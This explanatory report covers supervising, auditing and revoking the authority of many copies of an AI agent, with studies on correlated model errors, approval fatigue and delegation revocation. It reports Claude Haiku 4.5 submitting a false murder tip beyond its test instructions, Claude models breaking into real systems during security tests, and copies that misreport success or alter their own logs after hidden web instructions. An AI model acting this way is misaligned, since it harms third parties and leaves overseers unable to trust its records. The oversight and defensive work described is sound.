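With the first row's *ρ*, Ana's 12 copies would also be worth about 1.1 answers. The repeated runs did not influence one another. On each question, a model's answers clustered around some wrong value, so more answers only gave a more precise estimate of that value. The typical error for teams of 30 was 1.7% smaller than for a single run. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, it would have been at least 74% smaller.

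A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimous but wrong.

Discussion doesn't help much either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents built on the same model see one another's answers and revise their own, disagreement within the teams fell by 93%, but the agents' shared error hardly changed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "false consensus".

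Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test the largest models or allow extended reasoning, so their figures may not apply to the models behind a commercial agent. Kohli did include larger models, and the best single judge still did about as well as the whole panel or better.

### When different prompts or models help

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to make copies differ. In the estimation study, giving each agent a different method for breaking down the problem reduced the error by 4.6%, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for the number of prompts they had tried. Making the model's answers more random changed the error by about 1% at most. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that in a mathematics competition, prompt changes moved the score by about 2 points, while a stronger model moved it by 8. New wording should help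 more when the old wording caused the mistake. If "prefer direct flights" makes every copy ignore a much cheaper route, Ana can correct all 12 by editing one sentence.

Using different models makes more of a difference, but their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that the problem may not disappear as models improve.

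A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best one alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not reliably identify which one.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including some of the strongest available in June. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Chen also found that a mixed group does better than repeated runs of one model when the members are about equally good. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same, with an improvement of 6.6%, although no mixture beat their most accurate model. If Ana has one model that is clearly better than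 the rest, she should probably use it alone.

Checking gives better results than voting. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on solving problems and judging solutions. Models gained most when a model from a different family checked their work and least when they checked their own. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic.

Majority voting can help even when agents share some failures, and the most encouraging evidence comes from programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write the same program many times, using different models and programming languages, and ran the 48 best versions on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131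 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. So if Ana's instructions are ambiguous, a copy running on another company's model may still misread them in the same way.

A checker that shares the first copy's model can still be useful if it has something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the benefit to a narrower task and to fresh evidence, such as a source the checker looks up or a figure it recalculates. Jin and colleagues got some benefit from having the model examine one specific visual difference between two possible answers. This caught 23.9% of the errors the model had previously accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct answers. Ana would do better to have copy 2 compare the name and dates on the hotel's confirmation with the customer's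 original email than to ask it whether the booking looks right. An ordinary program could do part of that comparison without a language model.

### When one person's copies crowd out other people

So far, the person who loses money has been Ana or one of her customers. Copies can also harm people who have nothing to do with her.

In early 2026, the social network Moltbook opened as a place for AI agents to post and vote, and it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that only about 17,000 people owned those agents, or about 88 each. A short program could register millions more because the site did not limit how fast anyone could create accounts. The site also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli describing the network as "largely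 humans operating fleets of bots".

The figure of 88 is an average over registered accounts, so it doesn't show how many of them were active or whether a few people owned most of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* also points out that the database exposed the agents' access tokens, so an outsider could have acted as any of them. Nobody lost a seat or an appointment on Moltbook, but the case shows how easily one person can appear to be many, which would matter more where the number of participants affects the outcome.

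Suppose a consulate gives out visa appointments by lottery. Eighty-eight people enter once each, and one person enters through 12 copies of an AI agent. That person has 12 of the 100 entries, and therefore a 12% chance of getting any given appointment, while each of the others has a 1% chance.

Copies can tie up goods that their owner never buys. If 12 copies each place a free one-day hold on a different seat while one customer decides, other travellers see 12 fewer seats.

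In a public consultation, copies of one resident's AI agent could send a city 600 differently worded letters against night flights when 300 other residents have written one each. Officials who count letters would misjudge local opinion. They would be harder to mislead if they weighed the arguments instead, but they would still have 600 more letters to read.

Many copies can act for many people without crowding anyone out. If Ana's 12 copies request 12 visa appointments for 12 different travellers, each traveller has one request, just as if they had made it themselves. A limit of one request per owner would shut out travel agents and anyone who relies on an assistant. The fairer rule is to limit the requests made for each person who benefits, however many copies act for them.

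### Per-person caps and proof of personhood

A cap on each account is easy to enforce, but users can get around it by opening more accounts. A cap on each person requires some way to tell when two accounts belong to the same person. The consulate already sees applicants' passports, so it can apply the cap to each passport number. A ticket seller or a city holding a consultation usually has no such record, and creating one would mean collecting identity documents from everyone.

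A personhood credential would let a service count people without learning who they are. In a typical design:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential.
2. The applicant's phone stores the credential, which contains a secret number.
3. For each service, the phone combines the secret with the service's name to produce a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at the ticket seller and a different one at the city.
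4. A cryptographic proof shows the service that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential, without showing which one.
5. The service counts requests under each pseudonym and refuses any above the cap.

If all 12 copies had to use one person's credential, they would share one pseudonym and one cap. The service would still have to count atomically. Otherwise, the copies could all claim a ticket at the same moment and exceed the cap, just as Ana's copies exceeded her budget.

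The main objection to credentials is the risk to privacy. To get one, people have to show an issuer their documents or let it scan their face or eyes, and a leak from the issuer would expose that information. People might later need a credential designed to limit ticket sales just to speak online. An employee who wants to criticise her employer in a consultation may not trust a promise that nobody can trace her pseudonym. People without documents might also be unable to take part.

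Supporters reply that the alternative is often worse for privacy, because services that can't tell people from copies will ask for passports or phone numbers. With unlinkable pseudonyms, the issuer doesn't learn where people use their credentials, and two services can't use the pseudonyms to match their records.

The reply is a good answer to the fear of being tracked across services. It does less to address exclusion or the issuer's power. Having several issuers would ease both problems, but a person with credentials from three issuers could claim three times the cap. To prevent that, the issuers would have to compare lists of applicants, which would bring back some of the privacy risk.

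Credentials are also easy to lend. Someone who wants 12 places in a lottery could pay 11 people to lend theirs. That is slower and more expensive than starting 11 copies, so a cap would still reduce crowding, especially where a place is worth less than the price of a borrowed credential.

Strong privacy also makes it harder to find who is responsible when something goes wrong. The ticket seller can enforce its cap without knowing who Ana is, but if one of her copies places a fraudulent order, the seller will need more than the pseudonym to trace the copy to her.

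## How can an owner supervise many copies and find out what each one did?

A ticket seller that traces a fraudulent order to Ana will want to know which copy placed it and why. Ana may not know, because she can watch only a few copies at a time and has to learn about the rest from their records.

### How many copies one person can watch

Researchers who study teams of people and robots have a formula for the number of machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. They imagine a simple robot that drives in the direction its user chooses until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The time it can work usefully without attention is its neglect time (*NT*). The effort of setting it going again, which is roughly the time the user spends on it, is the interaction effort (*IE*). Each robot takes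 up a fraction *IE* / (*IE* + *NT*) of the user's time, so

fan-out = (*NT* + *IE*) / *IE* = *NT* / *IE* + 1.

The 1 stands for the robot the user is attending to, and *NT* / *IE* is the number of other robots the user can serve before that one needs attention again.

Suppose each of Ana's copies can work unattended for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of her time. Her fan-out, the number of copies she can supervise at once, is 18 / 2 + 1 = 10, but she keeps 12. A full round of visits takes her 24 minutes, so each copy is left alone for 22 minutes, 4 minutes longer than it can work unattended.

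The estimate of 10 copies is optimistic because it leaves Ana no time for the phone. The formula also assumes that the copies need her one at a time, when several may need her at once. Olsen and Goodrich say that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the user has to remember what each one is doing. If Ana needs an extra minute to recall which customer a copy is serving, her fan-out drops to 18 / 3 + 1 = 7. Harder tasks shorten the neglect time, and so does distrust, because a user who doubts a robot intervenes sooner.

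More seriously, a copy may not stop when it goes wrong. The simple robot halts at a tree, but a copy that has misread a date can book the flight, report success and move on to the next customer. Olsen and Goodrich describe robots that similarly make fast progress toward a target while heading into a dead end. Users often noticed the problem before the robot detected it, but only because they were watching. Ana should therefore base the 18 minutes on how soon a mistake could become expensive, which may be long before the copy asks for help.

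She could also measure her fan-out directly by adding copies until the number of correct bookings per hour stops rising. In Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai usually runs three or four coding sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed. This is one person's habit, but three or four sessions is far fewer than the hundreds of agents one command can now start.

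### How carefully people approve actions

Ana could have every copy ask for her approval before it acts. The requests would get her attention at the right moment, but over time she would check them less carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers to do coding work, and once in each session the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If each of Ana's 12 copies made five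 requests an hour, she would reach 50 requests within the first hour.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ana would. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was comparing human review with its own product, an automated check called auto mode. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

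Some users have given up reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

People seem to read plans more carefully than individual steps. Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they are reading them. They may reject many over taste, though, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan. Ana would probably use two minutes better by reviewing one plan for a whole trip, with its dates, hotel and total price, than by approving thirty separate steps.

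### Deciding in advance when a copy must ask

An escalation rule states when a copy must stop and ask a person. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, use the phrase "judgment written in advance". Ana might write these rules:

- Ask before buying a non-refundable ticket that costs more than €300.
- Ask if the name on a booking differs from the name on the passport.
- Ask after two failed payments.
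- Never send passport details to an address outside the approved list, even if a customer requests it.

If Ana's 12 copies make 120 bookings a day and the rules stop 5% of them for her approval, she gets six questions and can spend ten minutes on each. If the rules stop half, she gets 60 and will soon be clicking "approve" without reading.

Auto mode has rules of both kinds. It never approves some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address. It also returns to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A limit on blocked actions is useful because nobody has to predict what will go wrong. For a group of copies, though, the program should count across all of them. Otherwise, if a change to an airline's website causes one blocked action in each of 12 copies, no copy reaches the limit of three.

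Kai has a simpler rule. He lets the agent work on his own code in auto mode, but when it reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he checks each review before it goes out. Ana could likewise check only the actions that affect people outside her business.

The airline can also set limits. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises services to cap spending on consequential actions, ask the customer for a fresh confirmation, and provide a receipt and a way to undo the result. These protections work even if an agent uses the customer's own browser session and the service can't tell that software is clicking.

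Ana also has to decide what a copy should do if she doesn't answer. Going ahead after an hour of silence would mean the rule only delayed the purchase, but the seat may be gone if the copy waits until morning. With a non-refundable ticket, losing the seat usually costs her less than buying a ticket she doesn't want.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Escalation rules cover only the situations their author thought of. In July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. The site gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia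 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Anthropic explained that they "did not rule out form submissions". A person would probably have understood that the ban on destructive submissions covered a false murder tip.

Claude sent the false tip on 18 July. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, so it did not mislead an inquiry, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar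 cases as minimal. The company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

The tip was in the police website's records, but the police didn't know to look for it until October. Keeping records is much easier than finding the one that matters, even for the company that makes the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

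The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Because Claude was reviewing Claude models, it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

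Ana has far fewer records and can start with a simpler check. Every evening, an ordinary program could compare each charge on her accounts with customers' requests and list any charge without a match. She would discover an unwanted purchase before anyone complained. The program would not catch something like the Philadelphia tip, though, because submitting a form creates no charge.

### What a useful record contains

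*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

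One proposal is to keep four types of record. Interaction records hold conversations and approvals, and action records hold what an agent did at the point where the action took effect. Delegation records show who gave authority to whom. Authorization transition records show when permissions changed, so that an investigator can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

For Ana, a usable set of records would need to contain the following.

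| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Copy: which instance acted, and which versions of the model and instructions it had | Was it copy 13 or copy 14? |
| Principal: the person or company it was acting for, and its owner | For whom did it act? |
| Authority: the permissions in force and who granted them | Was the action allowed? |
| Action: the exact request and its result | What happened? |
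| Inputs: the messages, web pages and notes the copy had read | What might have led to it? |
| Time: when each step took place | What came first? |
| Links: a number shared by all records of one task, and a reference to the previous record | Which records belong together? |

Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records each have one "on behalf of" entry. A leased copy's record would need two, one for the hirer and one for the owner.

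### Tracing one disputed booking

Suppose an employee of company A asks copy 13, one of the five copies A hires from Ana, for a refundable seat to Lisbon. The copy buys a non-refundable one, and the employee complains. If the records are complete, Ana can work backwards from the purchase.

1. The airline's action record shows that the booking subagent S bought a non-refundable seat for €230 at 10:04, as part of task 512.
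2. A delegation record for task 512 shows that at 10:01, copy 13 authorised S to buy one seat to Lisbon for at most €240 within the next hour. It doesn't mention refunds.
3. An interaction record shows that at 10:00, the employee asked copy 13 for a refundable seat.
4. The authorization records show that copy 13 had permission to make the purchase and that nobody had changed its permissions that morning.

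The word "refundable" disappeared between 10:00 and 10:01, so the mistake lies with copy 13. S and the airline followed the order they received.

Ana can then look at what copy 13 read. If she instructed it to choose the cheapest fare, she can correct that instruction and check the other 19 copies for the same mistake. If nothing it read explains the omission, she can tell from the records where the request changed but not why.

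The task number lets Ana match each order to its purchase. Without it, if all five copies at company A had ordered seats to Lisbon that morning, she would have to match them by time and price, and she could easily confuse two orders placed a minute apart at the same price.

### Where the trail breaks

If the copies shared credentials, neither S nor the airline could tell copy 13 from the others. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore require an agent that signs its own records to use a key tied to its own identity.

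Deleted copies cause a different problem, because their records may be lost with them. Owners have little reason to keep a copy running after it finishes its work, and a subagent may exist for only a few minutes. If copy 13 stored its working record only in its own memory and Ana shut it down at noon, the employee's original message may be gone. If Ana asked a new copy with the same model and instructions what happened, it could only guess, because it would never have seen the message. Repeating the task wouldn't establish what copy 13 did either, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

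Each copy should therefore send its records to separate storage while it works, and Ana should shut it down only after they have arrived. She also has to keep old versions of her instructions, or she won't know which rules copy 13 was following. Thirty days of storage may be too short, even for a flight booking. In the Philadelphia case, records kept that long would have expired 51 days before the police heard about the tip.

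Even complete records may be spread across several companies. Company A has the employee's message, S's operator has the order, and the airline has the record of the purchase. Company A may regard its messages as confidential, and S's operator may be reluctant to hand over a record that could show it was at fault. A shared task number helps only once the companies agree to cooperate.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that agents could exchange records as they work. Company A would then already have S's account of the order when the dispute began, and either side could notice if the other later changed its version. Each company would still store its own records, so this arrangement depends more on the companies' honesty than independent storage would.

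The last weakness is that a copy may be able to alter its own records. If copy 13 can write to the folder where its log is stored, it can also delete a line, by mistake or because it followed instructions hidden on a web page. Ana could also delete a line if it made her look responsible. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's own log is useful for finding faults but can't prove to anyone else what the agent did. They want services to record each request from an agent as it arrives, and an independent auditing service to sign and register the records.

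The auditing service would register the copies' records in a transparency log, a list that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The log issues a receipt for each entry, so nobody can plausibly deny later that the record existed, but the receipt doesn't show that the record was true. If copy 13 falsely wrote that the employee had asked for the cheapest seat, the log would preserve the false statement. Remote attestation provides evidence of which software created the record. It can reveal that a program was modified, but not that an unmodified program misunderstood a request.

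### Toward a common standard

Companies can already keep all of these records, but they have no common format for linking them. Kühlewind (2026) wrote in a May request to the IETF, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, that existing systems capture separate parts of an agent's behaviour but don't reliably connect an action to the person who started it, the authority behind it and any changes in permission along the way.

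The IETF declined the request in July but held a "birds of a feather" session on the subject at its November meeting in San Francisco. Participants in these sessions discuss whether a problem deserves a working group. The agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, the privacy of records and a draft charter, and it excluded presentations of draft solutions. Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposed architecture is still an individual draft, and its field names are placeholders.

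For now, Ana would have to agree on a format with each company herself. She might persuade company A and the firm that runs S, which both do business with her, but an airline is unlikely to change its records for one travel booker.

### What full records cost in privacy

The part of a record that is most useful for settling a dispute is often the most private. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares learning that a traveller visited several airline websites with learning that the traveller told an agent to find a cheap flight that would suit a medical condition and allow a secret trip to a job interview. An ordinary web log shows the website visits, but a full agent log could reveal the medical condition and the interview because it includes the traveller's instructions.

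Flanagan is particularly concerned about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities. If every copy used the same customer number with airlines, clinics and employers, anyone who obtained several of these records could combine them into a detailed account of the customer's life. Using a new number for each task reduces this risk while still linking the records of that task. Some risk remains because the customer's name and payment card also appear in many of the records.

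Ana could also keep private messages out of the shared records. A shared record would contain only a fingerprint of the message, and the company holding the original would produce it in a dispute. Anyone could then recompute the fingerprint to check that the message hadn't changed. For a short message, the fingerprint should also include a secret random value. Otherwise, an airline employee could compute fingerprints for likely phrases such as "needs a wheelchair" until one matched.

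Leased copies create a conflict between Ana and the hirer over the logs. If Ana receives the full logs of the copies at company A, she learns where its staff are travelling and perhaps which clients they are meeting. But without any logs, she can't check whether her own instructions caused the wrong booking. The lease could let company A withhold the messages and send Ana the rest of the logs, but require it to show her the relevant messages when someone disputes a booking.

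## Which copies should lose authority when a delegation is withdrawn?

An owner or hirer who has traced an agent's mistake, or wants to end an arrangement, has to withdraw the agent's authority. This is simple when the agent has only one source of authority. If only Ana authorised copy 7, then copy 7 and every subagent it authorised lose their authority when she withdraws her authorisation.

The booking subagent S is a harder case because it takes orders from both company A and company B. Both companies authorised S to use the airline's booking service, and S authorised a seat-selection subagent, T, at a third company. The delegation graph, a map of who authorised whom, has three arrows: A → S, B → S and S → T. Suppose A finds a cheaper booking service and withdraws A → S, while B still relies on S. If A's software offers a "revoke" command, its effect depends on how the programmers defined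 it.

| What the command revokes | Who loses authority | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The token A gave S | S, but only when it uses that token | T may still hold a token that S obtained with A's authority |
| The agent S | S, for both companies | B's bookings stop |
| S and everything below it | S and T, for both companies | B's bookings stop, and so does any other work that T does |
| Everything below A → S in A's own records | The agents that A can see | An agent elsewhere that depended only on A keeps its authority |
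| Every agent that has no other valid source | Nobody, because B still supports S and T | A needs to know about delegations at other companies |

In the last row, S can still use the airline's service, even though A wanted S to stop booking for its staff, because B also authorised S to use it. A has to check this permission separately from permission to spend A's money. Only A ever let S spend that money, so S and T both lose permission to spend it.

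### VERA's formula

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn the last row of the table into a formula:

Lost(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* − *e*)

- *G* is the delegation graph.
- *e* is the delegation that someone withdraws.
- *G* − *e* is the same graph without that arrow.
- reach(*G*) is the set of everyone in *G* who has authority. It contains the roots, which are the original sources of authority, and every agent that a chain of arrows connects to a root.
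- The minus sign between the two sets means "remove everything in the second set from the first".

The result is the set of agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. These are the agents for which every chain from a root uses *e*. A program can find them by following the arrows through the graph twice, once with *e* and once without it.

In the example with S, the roots are A and B, and *e* is A → S.

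reach(*G*) = {A, B, S, T}
reach(*G* − *e*) = {A, B, S, T}
Lost(*e*, *G*) = { }

No agent should lose authority. A command that revokes S and everything below it, which Liu and colleagues call a tree cascade, cuts off two agents too many. They call this over-revocation.

Now suppose A authorises copy 13, which runs at A, and copy 13 authorises H, a hotel agent at another firm. The graph is A → 13 → H. A then withdraws the delegation A → 13.

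reach(*G*) = {A, 13, H}
reach(*G* − *e*) = {A}
Lost(*e*, *G*) = {13, H}

If A's software follows delegations only within A's own records, it revokes copy 13 and misses H, which can go on booking rooms for A's staff. This is under-revocation, a security failure, whereas over-revocation interrupts legitimate work.

The rule itself is older than AI agents. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can revoke a user's privilege together with everything that the user passed on. Anyone who also received the privilege from somebody else keeps it. But a database has all its grants in one place, and Ana's graph covers several companies. Liu and colleagues therefore add a way for an outsider to check the answer:

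1. The company that grants a delegation signs it. The company that runs the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted.
2. When A withdraws a delegation, it signs the withdrawal.
3. The airline receives a list of the agents that lose authority. For every other agent, it receives a chain of signed delegations leading back to a root.
4. The airline checks the signatures and compares the two groups with a signed list of all agents, so that nobody can leave one out. It also checks that no agent in the "lost" group still has a delegation from a surviving agent.

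The list of accepted delegations in step 1 prevents someone from cutting off S by leaving B → S out of the evidence, which would make S look unsupported. Liu and colleagues tried 40 forgeries of this kind, and their program rejected them all. With 2,000 agents, finding the lost set took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the evidence took about half a second.

The evidence reduces privacy, because a chain from B to S shows that B is a customer of S. In the tests, the evidence was about two-thirds the size of the full graph, so a company that checks it could learn a good deal about other companies' arrangements.

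### Two withdrawals at once

Suppose B also drops S on the same afternoon. Removing either A → S or B → S alone takes authority from nobody, because the other delegation still supports S. A program that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the results will therefore revoke nobody, although S and T no longer have any source of authority.

The mistake resembles the overspent hotel budget, where every copy relied on a figure that the others were about to change. The remedy is to remove all the withdrawn delegations before looking for surviving chains. If *R* is the set of withdrawn delegations,

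Lost(*R*, *G*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* − *R*).

Here that gives {S, T}. A program can also process the withdrawals one after the other, provided that it updates the graph after each.

Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs. Combining the separate answers for each withdrawal missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets, and five agents in the worst case. All the withdrawals in each set concerned the same shared agent, so the problem would be rarer among withdrawals chosen at random. But it is likely in an emergency. If S leaked its customers' data, A and B would probably both drop S within hours.

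### How often the choice of target matters

Liu and colleagues tested how often the targets differ by building 25 small cases in LangGraph, a software framework for multi-agent workflows, and running each one 20 times. Seven were fixed workflows and 18 were variations on customer support. In 13 cases, at least one agent had more than one source of authority, and in 8, companies shared an agent.

They then replayed the records 1,960 times, withdrawing one delegation each time. The tree cascade chose the right agents to cut off in 35.7% of withdrawals. A cascade limited to one company's records did so in 49.0%, but it missed at least one agent in all 880 withdrawals that should have affected an agent at another company. In the 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid source of authority, VERA's formula always preserved that agent, while the tree cascade always cut it off.

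Liu and colleagues define the right answer as the one the formula gives, so the formula's perfect score shows only that their program works. The failures of the other targets are more informative, but they come from just 25 constructed cases. The 20 runs of each case were identical repeats, so the 320 withdrawals probably represent 16 different ones.

The errors were larger in random graphs. In graphs of 100 to 2,000 agents, the tree cascade cut off too many agents in every withdrawal tested, with average excesses ranging from 5.9 agents in the smallest, sparsest graphs to 79.7 in the largest, densest ones. In another 200 random graphs, the cascade cut off too many agents in 63.5% to 100% of withdrawals, depending on how Liu and colleagues chose the delegation to remove. They present these graphs as stress tests, so the figures don't show how often real owners would face the problem.

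There is less evidence from real software. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 published LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a point with several incoming arrows. The formula requires a graph without loops, which left 18. In those, the tree cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of arrows. However, the arrows show how control passes through a program, and passing control does not always grant authority.

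### Where the formula gives the wrong answer

VERA's formula keeps a copy authorised as long as it has any one valid source, but a leased copy usually needs two. Copy 13 should work for company A only while both Ana and A agree to it. If only Ana withdraws her authority, a chain from A to copy 13 remains, so the formula leaves the copy authorised. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a rule requiring every source, or a certain number of them, needs a different formula. Ana could use VERA's formula for S, but she would have to change it for her eight leased copies.

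The order of grants can matter too. Suppose A authorises S on Monday, S authorises T on Tuesday, and B authorises S on Wednesday. On Friday, A withdraws its authorisation. The current graph still contains B → S → T, so T keeps its authority, even though S chose T while working only for A. B may never have wanted T involved. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) and *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) both cite work showing that the current graph is sometimes not enough for a correct revocation, which may depend on the history of grants.

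An agent that keeps its authority may also have to change credentials. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes a design in which S could continue after A's withdrawal only by switching, in a single step, to authority that doesn't depend on A. Otherwise S might keep booking for B with A's token.

Copying creates another gap. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* points out that systems such as VERA track delegations, but an agent that changes over time also has predecessors, siblings and earlier versions that someone can restore. If Ana revokes copy 13 and later restores it from a backup, she has to make sure it doesn't come back with working credentials. If she started copy 14 with a duplicate of copy 13's key, the graph may show one agent when two are running.

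VERA also doesn't cover how notice of a withdrawal reaches the airline. The airline can apply the withdrawal only after hearing of it, and even then S may have work in progress.

### Why the reason for a withdrawal matters

When an employee moves to another department, the company usually wants colleagues to keep the permissions the employee gave them. If the employee abused their own permissions, it makes sense to cancel the ones they gave to colleagues as well. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019) use this contrast in *The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation* to explain why no single method suits every withdrawal. They formalise eight methods, which differ in three respects, from an earlier classification by Hagström and colleagues.

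The answer depends partly on whether the withdrawal is local or global. Suppose Ana retires copy 7, which had authorised a subagent to handle refunds. After a local withdrawal, the subagent carries on under a new grant directly from Ana. After a global withdrawal, it loses its authority unless it also has that authority from another source.

A revocation can also be weak or strong. Suppose Ana authorised copies 1 and 2 to issue refunds, and copy 2 then gave copy 1 the same permission. Copy 1 starts sending refunds to strangers, so Ana withdraws her grant to it. A weak revocation leaves copy 1 with the permission it received from copy 2, and VERA's formula gives the same result. With a strong revocation, Ana also cancels copy 2's grant to copy 1, which she can do because copy 2's authority came from her. Company A could not use a strong revocation to cancel B's grant to S, since B's authority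 doesn't depend on A.

Finally, Ana can suspend a grant instead of deleting it. That would suit a copy under investigation, because she could restore the earlier arrangement if the copy turned out to be harmless.

VERA's formula therefore works well when someone ends an arrangement but still trusts the agents involved. If the owner has stopped trusting an agent, the formula can revoke far too little. After keys are stolen, the owner has to consider every key the thief might have, whoever granted it. Liu and colleagues accept that in such cases it may be better to revoke a whole agent, or everything at one company.

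Suppose a thief steals the key for copy 7, and Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that the thief also has the keys for her other 11 copies. If the thief could use those keys to buy €20,000 of tickets before anyone noticed, leaving them active has an expected cost of 0.05 × €20,000 = €1,000. If replacing them would cost her €200 in delayed bookings, she should replace all 11. When company A only changes supplier, there is no thief to stop, so cutting off B would cost money for no benefit.

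### The Salesloft Drift breach

In 2025, many companies used Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product, to answer website visitors. Drift held tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the firm's code repositories between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud servers and took customers' tokens. The intruder used them from 8 to 18 August to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts, as Google's Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

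A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thief access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Giving each customer a separate token did not contain the theft.

A delegation graph would not have shown which tokens to cancel, because each customer had validly authorised Drift and the thief was using genuine tokens. The companies had to guess how far the theft went, and they cut off more access several times. The dates below come from Google, Salesloft and Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025).

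| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August | Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift |
| 28 August | Google announced that it had revoked the tokens of Drift Email and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
| 28 August, later | Salesforce disabled all connections to Salesloft, including products other than Drift |
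| 5 September | Salesloft took Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce restored the Salesloft connections, except Drift |
| 16 September | Salesloft brought Drift back online |

The revocation on 20 August was too narrow. Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. Larsen and colleagues later found that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

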